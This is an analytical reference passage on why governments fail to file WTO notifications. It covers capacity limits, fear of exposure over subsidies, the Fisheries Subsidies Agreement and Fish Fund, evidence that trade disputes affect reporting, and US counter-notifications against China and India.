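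The study has limits. Staff at Peru's trade ministry carried it out after Peru had proposed the project, and whether a description is "clear" is a matter of judgement. They checked whether the form was complete, but did not check the summaries' accuracy against the texts of the rules. But the companies' replies support the study's main finding. The companies rated the products covered and the description of the measure as the two most important items on the form, and governments did poorly on both.

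Language was the companies' most common complaint, at 36% of replies. Governments must write the notification in English, French or Spanish but can draft the rule in any language. About 43% of the rules in the regular sample were in English and 19% in Chinese, and only about 4% of the notifications came with a translation. A company may therefore be able to read only a one-sentence summary of a hundred-page rule.

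Governments, which run the notification system, seem more satisfied with it than companies are. In the WTO survey, 60% of responding members were very or rather satisfied with the quality and completeness of SPS notifications, though richer members were somewhat less satisfied. Almost half complained that links to the proposed measures were missing.

The growing number of notifications also makes the relevant ones harder to find. Cernat, a senior trade official at the European Commission, estimated that an exporter of kitchen equipment might have to scroll through over 700 of some 50,000 TBT notifications. The WTO and two partner organisations run a free service called ePing that alerts users to new notifications. By Cernat's latest figure, it had about 21,000 users worldwide, and he estimated that roughly 40% were from business. He suggested that AI tools could filter the notifications for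 individual companies. Better filters would depend on governments naming the products, but only 19% of the regular notifications in the APEC sample gave tariff numbers.

This is also why Downes doubted that the 10,000th notification was worth celebrating. He noted that Brazil, one of the most frequent filers, had a reputation for being thorough but not very selective, and had notified a quality standard for fermented drinks that seemed to have nothing to do with health. The Secretariat had long acknowledged that counting notifications is a poor way to judge how transparent members are.

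But Downes still saw some value in the system. In one case, the United States used an EU notification to object to a requirement that vets certify day-old chicks on the day of inspection. The EU had already agreed to soften the requirement, and after further talks the United States changed its own procedures to fit the amended rule. Exchanges like this depend on a notification that is early and clear enough for another government to spot the problem.

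The SPS Committee set up a working group on transparency in 2025, partly to improve notifications. At its sixth meeting, in November 2026, members were still discussing how to describe measures and their likely effects on trade, how to give readers access to the texts, and how to explain departures from international standards (WTO, 2026).

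## Missing notifications and the limits of government capacity

Governments that miss WTO notifications usually blame complicated forms and a shortage of staff. Hoda followed several years of debate in Geneva and concluded that most members now attribute the gaps to these problems rather than to wilful neglect. This explanation fits the poorest members well but larger ones less well, because their trade officials often have the staff to write a report but cannot get the information from the rest of their government.

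### Inside the government

Suppose a province sells land cheaply to a battery maker. Before the central government can report this subsidy, its officials have to learn about the sale, decide that it is notifiable, obtain the figures, draft the report and get it cleared.

Robert Wolfe, a Canadian trade scholar, drew partly on confidential interviews with officials to explain why governments fail to submit reports. In *Is World Trade Organization Information Good Enough?* (2018), he writes that trade officials often know little about complicated domestic programmes, and that the officials who run those programmes do not think in WTO terms. Provincial officials may never have heard of the SCM Agreement. Wolfe cites research on China by the legal scholar Henry Gao, who found that the central government met its transparency duties better than local governments did, and that local officials were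 especially unfamiliar with WTO rules.

A very small government may fail to notify because no official is free to ask other agencies for the information. When Hoda was at the WTO in the late 1990s, the Secretariat asked delegations why they were not notifying. One representative replied that their country had two officials in Geneva to cover every international organisation there, and two more in the capital. Hoda concluded that the main problem was a lack of people to gather information from different agencies, and that unfamiliarity with the rules mattered less.

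If the trade ministry does learn of the land sale, it must decide whether the subsidy is "specific". In *Bringing a fisheries subsidies agreement to life* (2019), a set of slides for negotiators, Wolfe notes that specificity is not an economic concept, so an economist in a finance ministry would not necessarily know how to apply it. The trade ministry official who understands the legal test has to settle the question with the provincial official who knows the terms of the sale.

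Obtaining the figures can be harder still. Gao found that some Chinese ministries, especially those ranked above the trade ministry, such as the Ministry of Finance, treated its requests for information as attempts to take power from them. Officials also put domestic work first, because they thought some transparency duties, such as translating laws, benefited only foreigners. Wolfe points out that officials can supply the report's statistics on trade effects only if they understand other countries' trade patterns, which a provincial land office has no reason to study.

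According to Wolfe, notifications are easy to draft when a government has to supply facts or copies of laws, and harder the more it has to interpret or justify its measures. One of the hardest to draft is the notification of quantitative restrictions, which are bans, quotas and similar limits on imports or exports. The form is nine pages long, and the government must justify each restriction under WTO rules.

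The draft then needs clearance from ministries that may have to defend its contents abroad. Some governments hold reports back at this point, or never start them, because they fear criticism or a legal dispute. Outsiders cannot tell whether a minister blocked a missing report or nobody had time to write it.

Most of the obstacles Wolfe and Gao describe arise before anyone starts drafting a notification. Wolfe does not measure how long each step takes, so this is a judgement based on what officials find difficult. But it suggests that better forms and more training in filling them in would leave much of the problem unsolved.

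### Why some duties are easier than others

Wolfe ranks the three types of duty by difficulty. A one-time duty requires a government to find out what its policy is and report it once. He considers ad hoc duties, such as notifying a draft animal health rule, fairly straightforward too, because the report concerns a specific change. Regular duties require a government to monitor its own policy year after year, which is harder when another ministry is in charge of that policy.

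The available figures support the first part of this ranking, since the least-developed members have a better record on one-time notifications than on regular ones. Ad hoc duties may look easier partly because nobody can count the missing reports.

Wolfe also argues that governments notify more when the agency that makes a measure also notifies it and uses other countries' notifications. He finds this "virtuous circle" in food safety, where the experts who attend the SPS Committee often write the rules at home and need to know what their counterparts abroad are planning, so filing is part of their own work. Product rules fit this pattern less well because many ministries make them. Subsidies fit it even less, since delegates to the SCM Committee typically report to treasuries, which view public spending differently from the ministries and provinces that hand out the money.

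Farm subsidies are a useful comparison because agriculture experts review the reports on them in a separate committee. Hoda found that nearly all of the large trading nations had submitted at least 90% of the two main kinds of farm report, on domestic support and on export subsidies. The least-developed members also did slightly better on these reports than on those for other subsidies. The separate committee may not be the only reason, however. Hoda notes that governments had found their farm commitments politically difficult to make and were under pressure at home to ensure that others kept theirs.

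Research outside trade also suggests that the number of agencies matters. *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* (Carcelli, 2023) found that states running their foreign aid through one or two agencies were more likely to comply with an aid agreement than states that spread it over many. The study measured compliance with the agreement rather than timely reporting. Still, the states were aid donors, so poverty is unlikely to explain the difference. Under an AI agreement, a state could copy the food-safety arrangement by having the agency that receives companies' reports also send them abroad.

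### What the statistics say about capacity

*Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization* (Karlas and Parízek, 2019) was the first systematic statistical study of which members notify. Karlas and Parízek used data from 1995 to 2014 to calculate how far each member had met its one-time and regular notification duties. Compliance was well above 80% for the best members and below 20% for the worst.

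They then tested five explanations for these differences, based on what states want from trade policy and on the characteristics of their institutions. The data supported four of them, most notably that states notified more when they had more administrative capacity and when they belonged to more international organisations. Compliance also rose strongly with the size of a member's economy.

Hoda's figures show a similar divide between the largest traders, whose record he found satisfactory overall, and the 35 least-developed members.

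| Regular report | Reports due from each member in the period | Least-developed members that filed none (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | 4 (2015 to 2021) | 22 |
| State trading enterprises | 6 (2012 to 2022) | 24 |
| Quantitative restrictions | 6 (from 2012) | 29 |

Six members of the group reported quantitative restrictions, four of them only once. The group as a whole therefore filed between 8 and 16 of the roughly 210 reports it owed, or 4% to 8%.

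These figures make it likely that capacity matters, but they do not show how much filing would improve if a poor country hired two more officials. A large economy has more officials, but it also has more exporters who benefit when other governments report, and more trading partners who notice when its report is missing. Any of these could produce the same correlation. Membership of international organisations is just as ambiguous, since a state may join many because it has a capable foreign ministry or because it believes in cooperation.

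A government's capacity is also partly its own choice. Hoda argues that daily changes in trade policy around the world matter too little to very small trading countries to justify a large staff. If so, a government given money for two more officials might reasonably assign them to other work.

A better test is to compare different reports from the same government, since its general capacity is the same for all of them. The least-developed members filed fewer reports on quantitative restrictions than on subsidies, even though they had six chances to file on restrictions and only four on subsidies in the period the table covers. This fits Wolfe's account, because the report on restrictions can require information from customs, security agencies and the environment ministry. Capacity also does not explain why Japan, Norway and the United States fall short on import licensing, or why several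 poor African countries are among the most frequent filers of draft rules. Karlas and Parízek's study did not cover ad hoc duties, so it could not have detected the African record on draft rules.

Administrative capacity also does not easily explain the decline in subsidy reports between the 2019 and 2025 cycles, because a state's capacity usually changes slowly. It better explains differences between countries.

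Karlas's *Self-Reporting Compliance in International Institutions* examined 39 treaties on arms control, the environment, human rights and trade, using records from 2000 to 2015. It found that state capacity mattered, but so did foreign policy orientation and the design of the reporting duty. The hypotheses about orientation concerned a state's interest in multilateral cooperation and a liberal international order, and those about design concerned how many states had to report and how often. This is encouraging for negotiators of a new duty, who can decide how often states must report but can do little about how well those states are run.

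### Help from the Secretariat

If a shortage of trained staff were the main obstacle, governments should welcome offers of help. A WTO Secretariat project helps officials from developing and least-developed members with several of the steps at which reports stall: identifying programmes that may be notifiable, gathering information and preparing a draft. The WTO invited 33 members to the round of 10–12 November 2026, but at the end of October only nine had said they would take part, and the committee's chair expressed disappointment.

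Even full success would have had a limited effect on the submission rate. If all nine were among the 93 members that had not filed for 2025 and then filed, the rate would rise from 44% to 49%. If the same were true of all 33, it would reach 64%.

The low response is consistent with the capacity explanation, because a government with four officials for all international organisations may be unable to spare one for three days. It could equally mean that these governments do not consider the report worth the effort, and some may have replied late. The chair planned to ask delegations why their reports were delayed, so the committee evidently lacks a full answer. He also stressed that assistance needs sustained follow-up to produce completed notifications. For example, an official may return home with a good draft but still need figures from the finance ministry.

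The Secretariat can do most of the work of notifying tariffs. It keeps a database of members' tariffs and imports. When a government has not sent its data, the Secretariat can collect them from official sources and add them once that government approves. Wolfe thinks this would be impossible for many other notifications. A subsidy report, for example, requires someone to decide what counts as a subsidy, whereas anyone can copy a published tariff.

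AI might reduce some of the remaining work. The SCM Committee's chair has announced a webinar for early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare notifications, and has invited members that have used such tools to contribute. An AI model could search a published budget for likely subsidies, compare each with the legal definition, and draft answers to the questionnaire in English, French or Spanish. This would most help small governments that publish their budgets and laws but have nobody to check them for subsidies.

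AI drafting tools would help much less where the information is unpublished or another ministry refuses to share it. An official would also have to check the draft, since a notification is a formal statement by the government. And if the tools make it easy to produce a plausible report from whatever is online, governments could submit more reports while still leaving out provincial subsidies and other unpublished programmes.

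### The fisheries agreement: a new duty with a fund

The WTO's newest notification duties allow a further test because they came with money to help governments carry them out. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which members adopted in June 2022, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, fishing of overfished stocks and fishing on the unmanaged high seas. It took effect on 15 September 2025, after two-thirds of WTO members accepted it. By 29 October 2026, 28 members had filed 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026).

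The agreement binds only the members that have accepted it. Freight News' *WTO calls for urgent action on fisheries subsidies* puts their number at 120, with 46 still to accept. That count includes all 27 EU member states, because a footnote in the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022) counts the EU's single acceptance as one for each of them. If the EU also reports for all of them, there are only 94 separate reporters, and 30% of them had filed something.

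What they had to submit, and when, depended on the type of report. The last column covers only the 34 notifications that the committee reviewed in October 2026.

| Report | Due | Concession in the agreement | Members whose reports the committee reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional fisheries bodies the member belongs to, with their rules and fish stocks | When the agreement took effect | Members may file jointly or send a web link | 17 |
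| Measures to carry out the agreement | By 15 September 2026 | None | 3 |
| Description of the member's fisheries laws | By 15 September 2026 | Members may send a web link | 3 |
| Vessels and operators the member has found fishing illegally | Every year | Members need not open investigations | 11 |
| Extra details on fisheries subsidies | With the regular SCM subsidy report | Most details only "to the extent possible" | Not part of this review |

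Every member bound from the start owed the second and third of these reports by September 2026. The agreement needed 111 acceptances to take effect, according to Marine Technology News' *Nepal Accepts WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, so at least 85 separate reporters owed at least 170 reports. At least 28 of the 78 notifications were of other kinds, so members had filed at most 50 of the 170, or 29%. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 44 notifications that the committee had not yet reviewed must also have been of other kinds.

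About two-thirds of those bound by these duties had filed nothing six weeks after the deadline, although by Wolfe's reasoning the duties should have been among the easier ones to meet. The main reports describe existing policy, a fisheries ministry holds most of the information, and a government can meet one of the duties with a web link.

It is too early to read much into this. The committee first met only in spring 2026. By then 12 members had reported their regional fisheries bodies, according to *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting*, a WTO account copied on the website of SUFE, a Shanghai university. In October the committee was still considering draft notification forms, so members had to meet the September deadline without agreed templates. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this delay by agreeing on the forms before the duty to notify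 begins.

Two other terms may have made the reports seem less urgent. Until September 2027, developing countries are exempt from legal disputes under the agreement's bans on subsidies for illegal fishing and overfished stocks, if the subsidies are for fishing in their own waters. The whole agreement will lapse in September 2029 unless members adopt more comprehensive rules by then or decide to keep it, so a small government might hesitate to build a reporting system for it.

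The money comes from the Fish Fund, to which 18 members had pledged about $20 million, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Opens Second Call for Fish Fund Grants* (2026). A developing country that has accepted the agreement can apply for up to $50,000 to assess its needs and up to $300,000 to carry out specific provisions. With support from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US foundation, a research institute also built a free self-assessment tool that helps governments collect the required information, according to Pew's *New Fisheries Subsidies Deal Now Needs Implementation* (2026).

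Governments have been keener on these grants than on the Secretariat's subsidy project. By October 2026 the fund had approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million, and 41 developing and least-developed members were benefiting.

The grants had not yet produced many notifications. At least eight of the 28 members that had filed, including the EU, Japan and the United States, are rich and cannot receive grants, so at least 21 of the 41 beneficiaries had not filed. But the fund approved its first project grants in November 2025, two months after the first reports fell due, and the money also pays for other work, such as changing national rules. The record of these 41 members over the next two or three years will therefore be better evidence of whether funding works.

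The most important information will be the hardest to obtain. In his 2019 slides, Wolfe advised negotiators to create a separate fisheries committee, because the delegates who handle subsidies usually come from treasuries. Negotiators did so, but they left the details of the subsidies in the ordinary SCM report, which most members do not file on time. Members must now add the type of fishing they subsidise and, where possible, the state of the fish stocks, the fleet's capacity, the names of the vessels and the catch. Trade officials will need most of this from the fisheries ministry, adding one more ministry to the several the report already depends on. The poorest members and those with small catches may supply the extra details every four years. For the others, the first full subsidy reports since the agreement took effect are due on 30 June 2027.

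## When governments choose not to notify

Some governments have the staff and information to report a subsidy but choose not to. They may fear that a trading partner will use the report against them, they may deny that the measure is a subsidy, or they may see no reason to report when so many others do not. These motives are hard to study because a government that wants to hide a programme can blame a shortage of staff.

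Trade experts disagree about how much such motives matter. Hoda concluded that most members attribute the gaps to complicated rules and too few staff. The legal scholar Luca Rubini accepts that capacity matters, but he considers the "fear of self-incrimination" the biggest obstacle to reporting subsidies. His argument appears in a chapter of *The WTO as Major Driver of Sustainable Development and its Reform Process* (2025), edited by Elisa Baroncini.

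### What a report gives away

A subsidy report contains much of the information another government needs to act against the subsidy. Under Article 19.4 of the SCM Agreement, for example, a countervailing duty may not exceed the subsidy per unit of the product, a figure the subsidising government should report where it can under Article 25.3.

Without a notification, evidence about a subsidy is hard to find. *WTO'ing a Resolution to the China Subsidy Problem* (Bown and Hillman, 2019) explains that a complaining government must prove that a government or public body was behind the support, that the terms were better than the market offered, and that the subsidy caused the harm. Secretive governments rarely publish this information. Companies may have some of it, but many fear that China will retaliate if they help with a case, and some worry about giving confidential data even to their own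 government.

A notification supplies some of the evidence on who paid and how much, but it does little to prove that the subsidy caused harm, which Bown and Hillman say is often the hardest part. Notifying is therefore riskiest for prohibited subsidies, which depend on exporting or on using domestic goods, and governments have the strongest reason to conceal them. A complainant does not have to prove that these subsidies caused harm, and a government that loses must withdraw them without delay.

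Legal action is slow, however. Bown and Hillman estimate that a complainant needs at least five or six years to bring and win a subsidy case and secure compliance, and the remedies generally apply only to the future.

### Why Article 25.7 reassures few governments

The negotiators of the SCM Agreement anticipated this fear. Under Article 25.7, members recognise that notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, its effects or its nature. A government that reports a grant therefore does not concede that the grant is illegal, or even that it is a subsidy.

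But Article 25.7 doesn't stop another government from using the reported amount, purpose and duration to build a complaint. Rubini adds that Article 25.9 works against Article 25.7, because it requires governments to answer questions in enough detail for others to "assess their compliance" with the agreement.

Other parts of the agreement offered stronger protection. Article 24.4 allows a member to ask a group of five independent experts about the nature of a subsidy it pays or plans to pay. Their opinion is confidential, and nobody may invoke it in a dispute over the harm that the subsidy causes. For the agreement's first five years, governments could also shield certain subsidies for research, poorer regions and environmental upgrades from challenge by notifying them, but members let that arrangement expire. The negotiators therefore knew how to protect a government that disclosed its subsidies,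 but they gave ordinary notifications no such protection.

This fear is also older than the WTO. In 1961 a report under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, blamed some missing notifications on governments' reluctance to expose themselves to charges of breaking the rules. The report argued that this reluctance was misguided. Governments could demand talks about a subsidy whether or not anyone had notified it, so silence brought no advantage, and notifying might dispel unfounded suspicions. Rubini notes that this argument did little to change how governments behaved. It also overlooked that a government can demand talks only about a subsidy it has heard of.

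Rubini mentions the argument that the WTO's strong dispute system, introduced in 1995, made governments more reluctant to report. If so, reporting should have improved after that system weakened. The Appellate Body has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. The United States has done this more than a hundred times, counting meetings since Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

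The submission rate for subsidy reports fell between the 2019 and 2025 cycles. Fear of litigation therefore cannot explain the recent decline, although it may still explain why some governments leave out particular programmes. Other governments can still impose countervailing duties without going to the WTO first, so reporting a subsidy carries some risk.

### Disagreement over what counts as a subsidy

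A government may leave out a measure because it does not consider the measure a subsidy. Bown and Hillman see this as a bigger problem than late notification. They argue that, at best, countries notify only the measures they believe to be subsidies.

The main dispute is about state-owned companies. The SCM Agreement covers support from "a government or any public body". A state-owned steel mill might, for example, sell cheap steel to a pipe maker. When China challenged US duties over such inputs, the Appellate Body held that a public body must possess or exercise governmental authority. Bown and Hillman argue that this effectively excludes support from Chinese state-owned companies from the agreement's definition of a subsidy. The agreement also covers private bodies that act on a government's instructions, but Bown and Hillman say these instructions are almost impossible to prove except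 in the most transparent countries.

Tax policy can have a similar effect. Bown and Hillman cite an OECD study in which primary aluminium made up 75% to 86% of the cost of semi-finished aluminium products. China restricted exports of the primary metal and did not fully refund value-added tax on them, but refunded the tax on exports of finished products. This favoured Chinese manufacturers, who could buy the metal more cheaply at home. Yet the SCM Agreement expressly allows governments to refund tax on exports, up to the amount charged on domestic sales, so China could conclude that it had nothing to notify.

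Zhou and Fang (2021) disagree that the rules are too narrow. In *Subsidizing Technology Competition*, which examines Chinese support for high technology, they argue that the existing rules pose no real obstacle to challenging the main types of subsidy. They add that China accepted extra obligations when it joined the WTO, and that any remaining difficulties apply to all members.

The two views are partly compatible because Zhou and Fang ask whether other governments could win a case, while Bown and Hillman ask whether China will volunteer the information. A programme may well be covered by the law even though the government funding it believes, sincerely or for convenience, that it is not. Either way, the programme is missing from the report that other governments see. This is one reason the United States has promoted counter-notification, a tool it has used against China and India.

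### When other governments are silent too

Karlas and Parízek found that governments also report less when others do not report. A government that files alone gives its competitors information and gets little in return. A government has little reason to be embarrassed by a missing report when more than half of the members have not reported either.

Yet most of the largest economies, which have the most subsidies to hide, did file for 2025. One explanation is that a government that wants to conceal a subsidy would do better to file on time and leave it out, because a missing report is easier to notice than a programme omitted from one.

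This suggests that deliberate concealment occurs mainly in incomplete reports from larger economies, while most missing reports come from governments with little capacity or interest in filing. Hoda and Rubini could then both be right about different governments. Nobody has tested this, and a test would require an independent list of each country's subsidies.

### A simple decision rule

The following rule is this reference's own illustration of how these motives combine with capacity. A government reports a measure when:

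b + p × s > c + e

Here b is the benefit of reporting, p is the chance that others detect the government's silence, and s is the cost of being caught. On the other side, c is the cost of preparing the report and e is the exposure it creates. (In the earlier formula for food-safety and product rules, p meant the share of rules that governments notify.)

Suppose a government pays battery makers a grant for every battery they export. In thousands of dollars, reporting the grant is worth 10 to the government, mostly because it helps central officials track spending, and preparing the report costs 15. Other governments have a 30% chance of noticing an omission, and being caught costs 5 in time spent answering questions in committee. Reporting also adds a 10% chance that an importing country will impose duties costing 400, so e, the expected cost of those duties, is 40.

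The left side is 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5 and the right side is 15 + 40 = 55, so the government does not notify. The table changes one condition at a time and also includes a training scheme that no trading partner would object to.

| Situation | b + p × s | c + e | Does the government report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export grant | 11.5 | 55 | No |
| Export grant, with help that cuts c to 5 | 11.5 | 45 | No |
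| Export grant, with p doubled to 0.6 | 13 | 55 | No |
| Export grant, with s raised to 200 | 70 | 55 | Yes |
| Harmless training scheme (e = 0) | 11.5 | 15 | No |
| Harmless training scheme, with help that cuts c to 5 | 11.5 | 5 | Yes |

When s is close to zero, so is p × s, however likely other governments are to notice. A government then reports only if b outweighs c and e together. This is why doubling the chance of detection barely matters in the example. With p at 0.3, s would have to exceed 150 before the government reported its export grant.

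Detection can also help in a way the table leaves out. The term e covers only the exposure that the report adds, which is small if other governments would have found the grant anyway. Better detection therefore lowers e even if nobody punishes governments for failing to report.

The rule also suggests that help with drafting gets harmless programmes notified, but not those a government has reason to hide. The training scheme goes unreported at first only because the paperwork takes more effort than it is worth.

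In real governments, the trade ministry may benefit from reporting while the industry ministry, which holds the information, faces the exposure. A report that would benefit the country as a whole might therefore not be filed.

### How small the penalty is

In the WTO, s appears to be small. Hufbauer (2021) points out in *Will Industrial and Agricultural Subsidies Ever Be Reformed?* that the rules impose no penalty on members that do not report their subsidies. Rubini adds that complainants normally attack the subsidy itself, and he does not expect any member to sue over a missing notification alone. Such a complainant would find it hard to show what trade benefit it had lost.

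Governments that don't notify a measure take a small legal risk. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *What happens when countries fail to notify new trade measures*, the failure can become part of a legal challenge to the measure and weaken the government's defense. This can happen only if another government discovers the measure and decides to bring a case.

The European Union has a much stronger system for its own members. Under its state aid rules, a government must notify the European Commission of new aid and wait for approval before paying it. Hufbauer explains that aid paid without this step is unlawful, and that the recipient has to pay it back if the Commission finds it incompatible with the rules. Companies that receive aid therefore have good reason to make sure their government has notified it.

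The EU has also narrowed the duty to notify. Under regulations from 2014, governments can grant many common types of aid without prior approval, and by Hufbauer's account more than 94% of new measures are now granted this way. The Commission still monitors these measures and can open its own investigations. The WTO Secretariat can do neither, so to copy the EU's system, WTO members would have to create an enforcer as well as a penalty.

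### Do trade disputes encourage reporting?

If governments report more when they expect others to enforce the rules, a legal dispute might improve reporting even among countries not being sued. In the working paper *Shining Light on Regulatory Policies*, Davis and Li (2023) tested this idea using data on 78,683 notifications of food-safety (SPS) and product (TBT) rules by 135 countries from 1995 to 2022.

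Davis and Li looked mainly at third parties, governments that join a dispute between others because they have an interest in it. A third party can follow the consultations and give its views to the judges. They expected third parties to learn what the rules require and to see that other governments are willing to enforce them.

Their method, difference-in-difference, compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose a third party's filings rise from 10 to 18 a year, while filings by similar countries outside the dispute rise from 10 to 12. The third party's filings grew by a factor of 1.8 and the others' by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, a 50% increase.

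Davis and Li compared each third party with countries that had the same record of taking part in disputes over the previous five years. They gave more weight to countries that resembled the third party in past notifications, income, trade, tariffs, democracy and quality of government, among other things. The ranges in the table cover the year of the complaint and the years after it.

| Group | Notifications counted | Estimated increase |
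|---|---|---|
| First-time third parties in a TBT dispute | TBT | 28.5% to 58.8% |
| First-time third parties in an SPS dispute | SPS | 31.4% to 59.5% |
| Countries that depend on tuna exports, after the tuna case | TBT | 16.6% to 34.5% |
| Complainants | Both | 33.5%, in the first year only |
| Respondents (the governments sued) | Both | None |

The average country in the data filed about eight regular TBT notifications a year, so an increase of this size would mean roughly two to five more. In the years before the dispute, third parties' filings did not differ significantly from those of comparable countries, which supports the view that joining the dispute caused the increase.

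When Davis and Li counted every dispute a country joined, not just its first, the increase in filings was smaller, at 14.6% in the year of the dispute. This fits learning better than fear of enforcement, since each new case should remind governments that others enforce the rules, while a country can learn the basics only once. An SPS delegate they interviewed also called notifying "a hard process to learn". In the decision rule, joining a dispute may lower c more than it raises s. If so, training could achieve much the same result without a dispute.

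### The tuna case

The tuna case helps answer the objection that governments choose whether to become third parties. A government that joins its first dispute may also be hiring trade lawyers, and those lawyers may file more notifications. China, for example, deliberately joined many disputes as a third party after it entered the WTO in 2001, to learn how the system worked. Davis and Li can match countries on income or trade, but not on a decision to take the WTO more seriously.

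In 2008 Mexico challenged the US rules for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", which put a heavier burden on fish from the waters where Mexico's fleet worked. Other tuna exporters had a stake in the outcome whether or not they joined the case, so Davis and Li compared the countries most dependent on tuna exports with similar countries, leaving out Mexico and the United States. The tuna exporters went on to file more TBT notifications but not more SPS notifications. Because the case concerned a product label, this is what one would expect if it had prompted the change.

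The evidence is still thin. It comes from one dispute, and the effect was smaller when Davis and Li defined tuna dependence by exports in 2007, before the case began. Their list of countries that were among the top tuna exporters in at least one year includes landlocked Afghanistan, Armenia and Mali, so it may reflect re-exports or errors in trade data. Some of the island states on the list averaged about one TBT notification every two years, so even a 34.5% increase would mean less than one extra notification a year for them.

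### What the notification counts leave open

Davis and Li counted notifications, so a rise could mean more rules rather than better reporting. A dispute about product standards could prompt either. They acknowledge that their data are not a complete list of policy changes. The study covers only countries that had filed at least once, so it cannot show whether a dispute would persuade a government that has never notified anything.

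The study also did not cover subsidies, where governments probably worry more about exposure. A government might learn from a dispute how to report its subsidies and also become more reluctant to report them.

Most of the data also come from the years when the Appellate Body was working. Governments still bring cases, such as Brazil's November 2026 request for a panel over US import duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). But the effect may now be weaker if third parties file more notifications because they see that members can enforce the rules, whereas it may have survived if they file more because they have learned how.

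Governments can also influence one another without a court. *Backtracking Under Scrutiny* (Lam, 2026) covers 50,599 SPS and TBT notifications from 2010 to 2024 and finds that governments later modified 3,434 of the proposed rules, or about 7%. Modifications seemed more likely when other governments commented. For Canada, the predicted chance was 6.1% without a comment and 10.8% with one. These figures may be too high, because Lam seems to count any follow-up that does more than announce a rule's adoption as a modification, which could include a longer comment period. Controversial rules may also attract more comments and need more changes, so the comments may not cause the whole difference.

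If comments lead governments to change their rules, a regulator that wants to protect domestic firms has a reason not to notify. Lam's data include only notified rules, so they cannot show how many regulators withheld notifications to avoid comments.

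## Reports by other governments: counter-notifications and committee questions

A government can report a measure that another government has not notified, but this counter-notification takes a lot of research, so governments more often ask written questions or raise concerns in committee. Outside researchers collect some of the missing information without relying on notifications.

### How counter-notification works

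Under Article 25.10 of the WTO's SCM Agreement, a government that thinks another has failed to notify a subsidy first raises the matter with that government. If the other government does not then notify the subsidy "promptly", the complaining government can bring it to the notice of the SCM Committee. The agreement does not define "promptly", set a standard of evidence or specify what the committee should do with the information. Under Article 24.3, the committee may ask its five independent experts whether a subsidy exists. But WTO committees decide by consensus, so the accused government could block the request.

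The Agreement on Agriculture has a simpler procedure. Under Article 18.7, any member may tell the Committee on Agriculture about a measure that it thinks another member should have notified, without first contacting that member.

Kwa and Lunenborg (2019), in *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO*, list similar provisions for state trading enterprises, services, safeguards (temporary import restrictions) and quantitative restrictions. Only the procedure for quantitative restrictions sets a deadline for the accused government, which has two months to correct the information. If it does not comment, the Secretariat enters the accuser's version in the WTO's database. A government that ignores a counter-notification about a subsidy faces no such consequence.

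The SPS and TBT Agreements do not provide for counter-notification, so governments have no formal way to report another's unnotified food-safety or product rule, even though nobody can count the missing notifications under these agreements. The Secretariat has told members that they can raise a specific trade concern instead.

### US filings on Chinese subsidies

China joined the WTO in 2001 and filed its first subsidy report in 2006, covering 2001 to 2004. Its second, filed in 2011, covered 2005 to 2008. Neither included any provincial or local government subsidies, according to the *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (2017) by the US Department of Commerce and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which represents the United States at the WTO.

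In October 2011 the United States counter-notified 200 Chinese subsidy measures dating from 2004 onwards, many of them provincial or local. US officials had found them through countervailing duty investigations, a trade union's petition about Chinese support for green energy, and their own research. Although the agreement did not require it, they attached a full translation of every legal document, and the filing ran to several hundred pages.

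Before each of its next three filings, the United States sent China written questions under Article 25.8. It asked about a wide range of industries in October 2012. China had not answered by October 2014, so the United States counter-notified 110 measures that month, covering steel, semiconductors, aluminium and other metals, textiles, fisheries and economic stimulus programmes.

The third filing, in October 2015, came after questions from April 2014 went unanswered. It listed more than 60 measures supporting what China called strategic emerging industries, including new energy vehicles, biotechnology and next-generation information technology. The fourth, in spring 2016, listed more than 40 fisheries measures, such as fuel subsidies, tax exemptions and grants for new equipment. The United States had found many of these in the WTO Secretariat's report for a review of China's trade policy,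 where any other government could have found them too.

According to the US agencies, China never gave a complete answer. They report that China said it had already notified some of the measures and that the United States had "misunderstood" others, and that it refused to discuss the matter bilaterally.

China later reported more. It filed its third report, for 2009 to 2014, shortly after the October 2015 counter-notification, though it included very few of the programmes on the US lists. In July 2016 it reported provincial and local subsidies for the first time, some of which had first appeared in a US counter-notification. But most of the programmes had already ended, according to the *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (USTR and U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), so reporting them was of little use to other governments.

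In July 2019 China reported about 500 programmes, including at least two from every province. The US agencies called this only a minor step forward, because the report still left out important subsidies and included some programmes that China did not need to notify. China's July 2023 report covered over 150 programmes, which the agencies said were mostly social welfare programmes or otherwise not notifiable.

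China went from reporting no provincial subsidies to reporting some from every province within eight years of the first US filing. The filings probably helped, but the United States was also challenging Chinese provincial subsidies in WTO disputes during those years. China also faced pressure from its trade policy reviews, regular examinations in which other members can question a government about all its trade policies. It filed its fourth subsidy report more than a year late, the day before its 2018 review.

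The United States has since relied on questions. It sent China an extensive set about the 2023 report, including some about programmes China had not notified, and another set in 2024. It had also asked China's enquiry point in 2020 for measures on semiconductors and fisheries. China refused and, according to the US agencies, had no valid reason to do so.

### Filings on Indian farm support

The United States filed the first counter-notification under the Agreement on Agriculture on 4 May 2018 (USTR, *United States Issues First-Ever WTO Counter Notification Against India's Market Price Support*, 2018). The agreement was then 23 years old. The filing concerned India's support for wheat and rice from 2010–11 to 2013–14, according to World Grain.

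India had reported this support, but the United States argued that India had miscalculated the amounts. New Food's *U.S. targets India's market price support in first-ever WTO counter notification* lists several of the US objections. The United States said India had left out bonuses paid by state governments and had not given the total value of its wheat and rice harvests, which other members need to check whether India is within its limit. It also disputed how India converted currencies.

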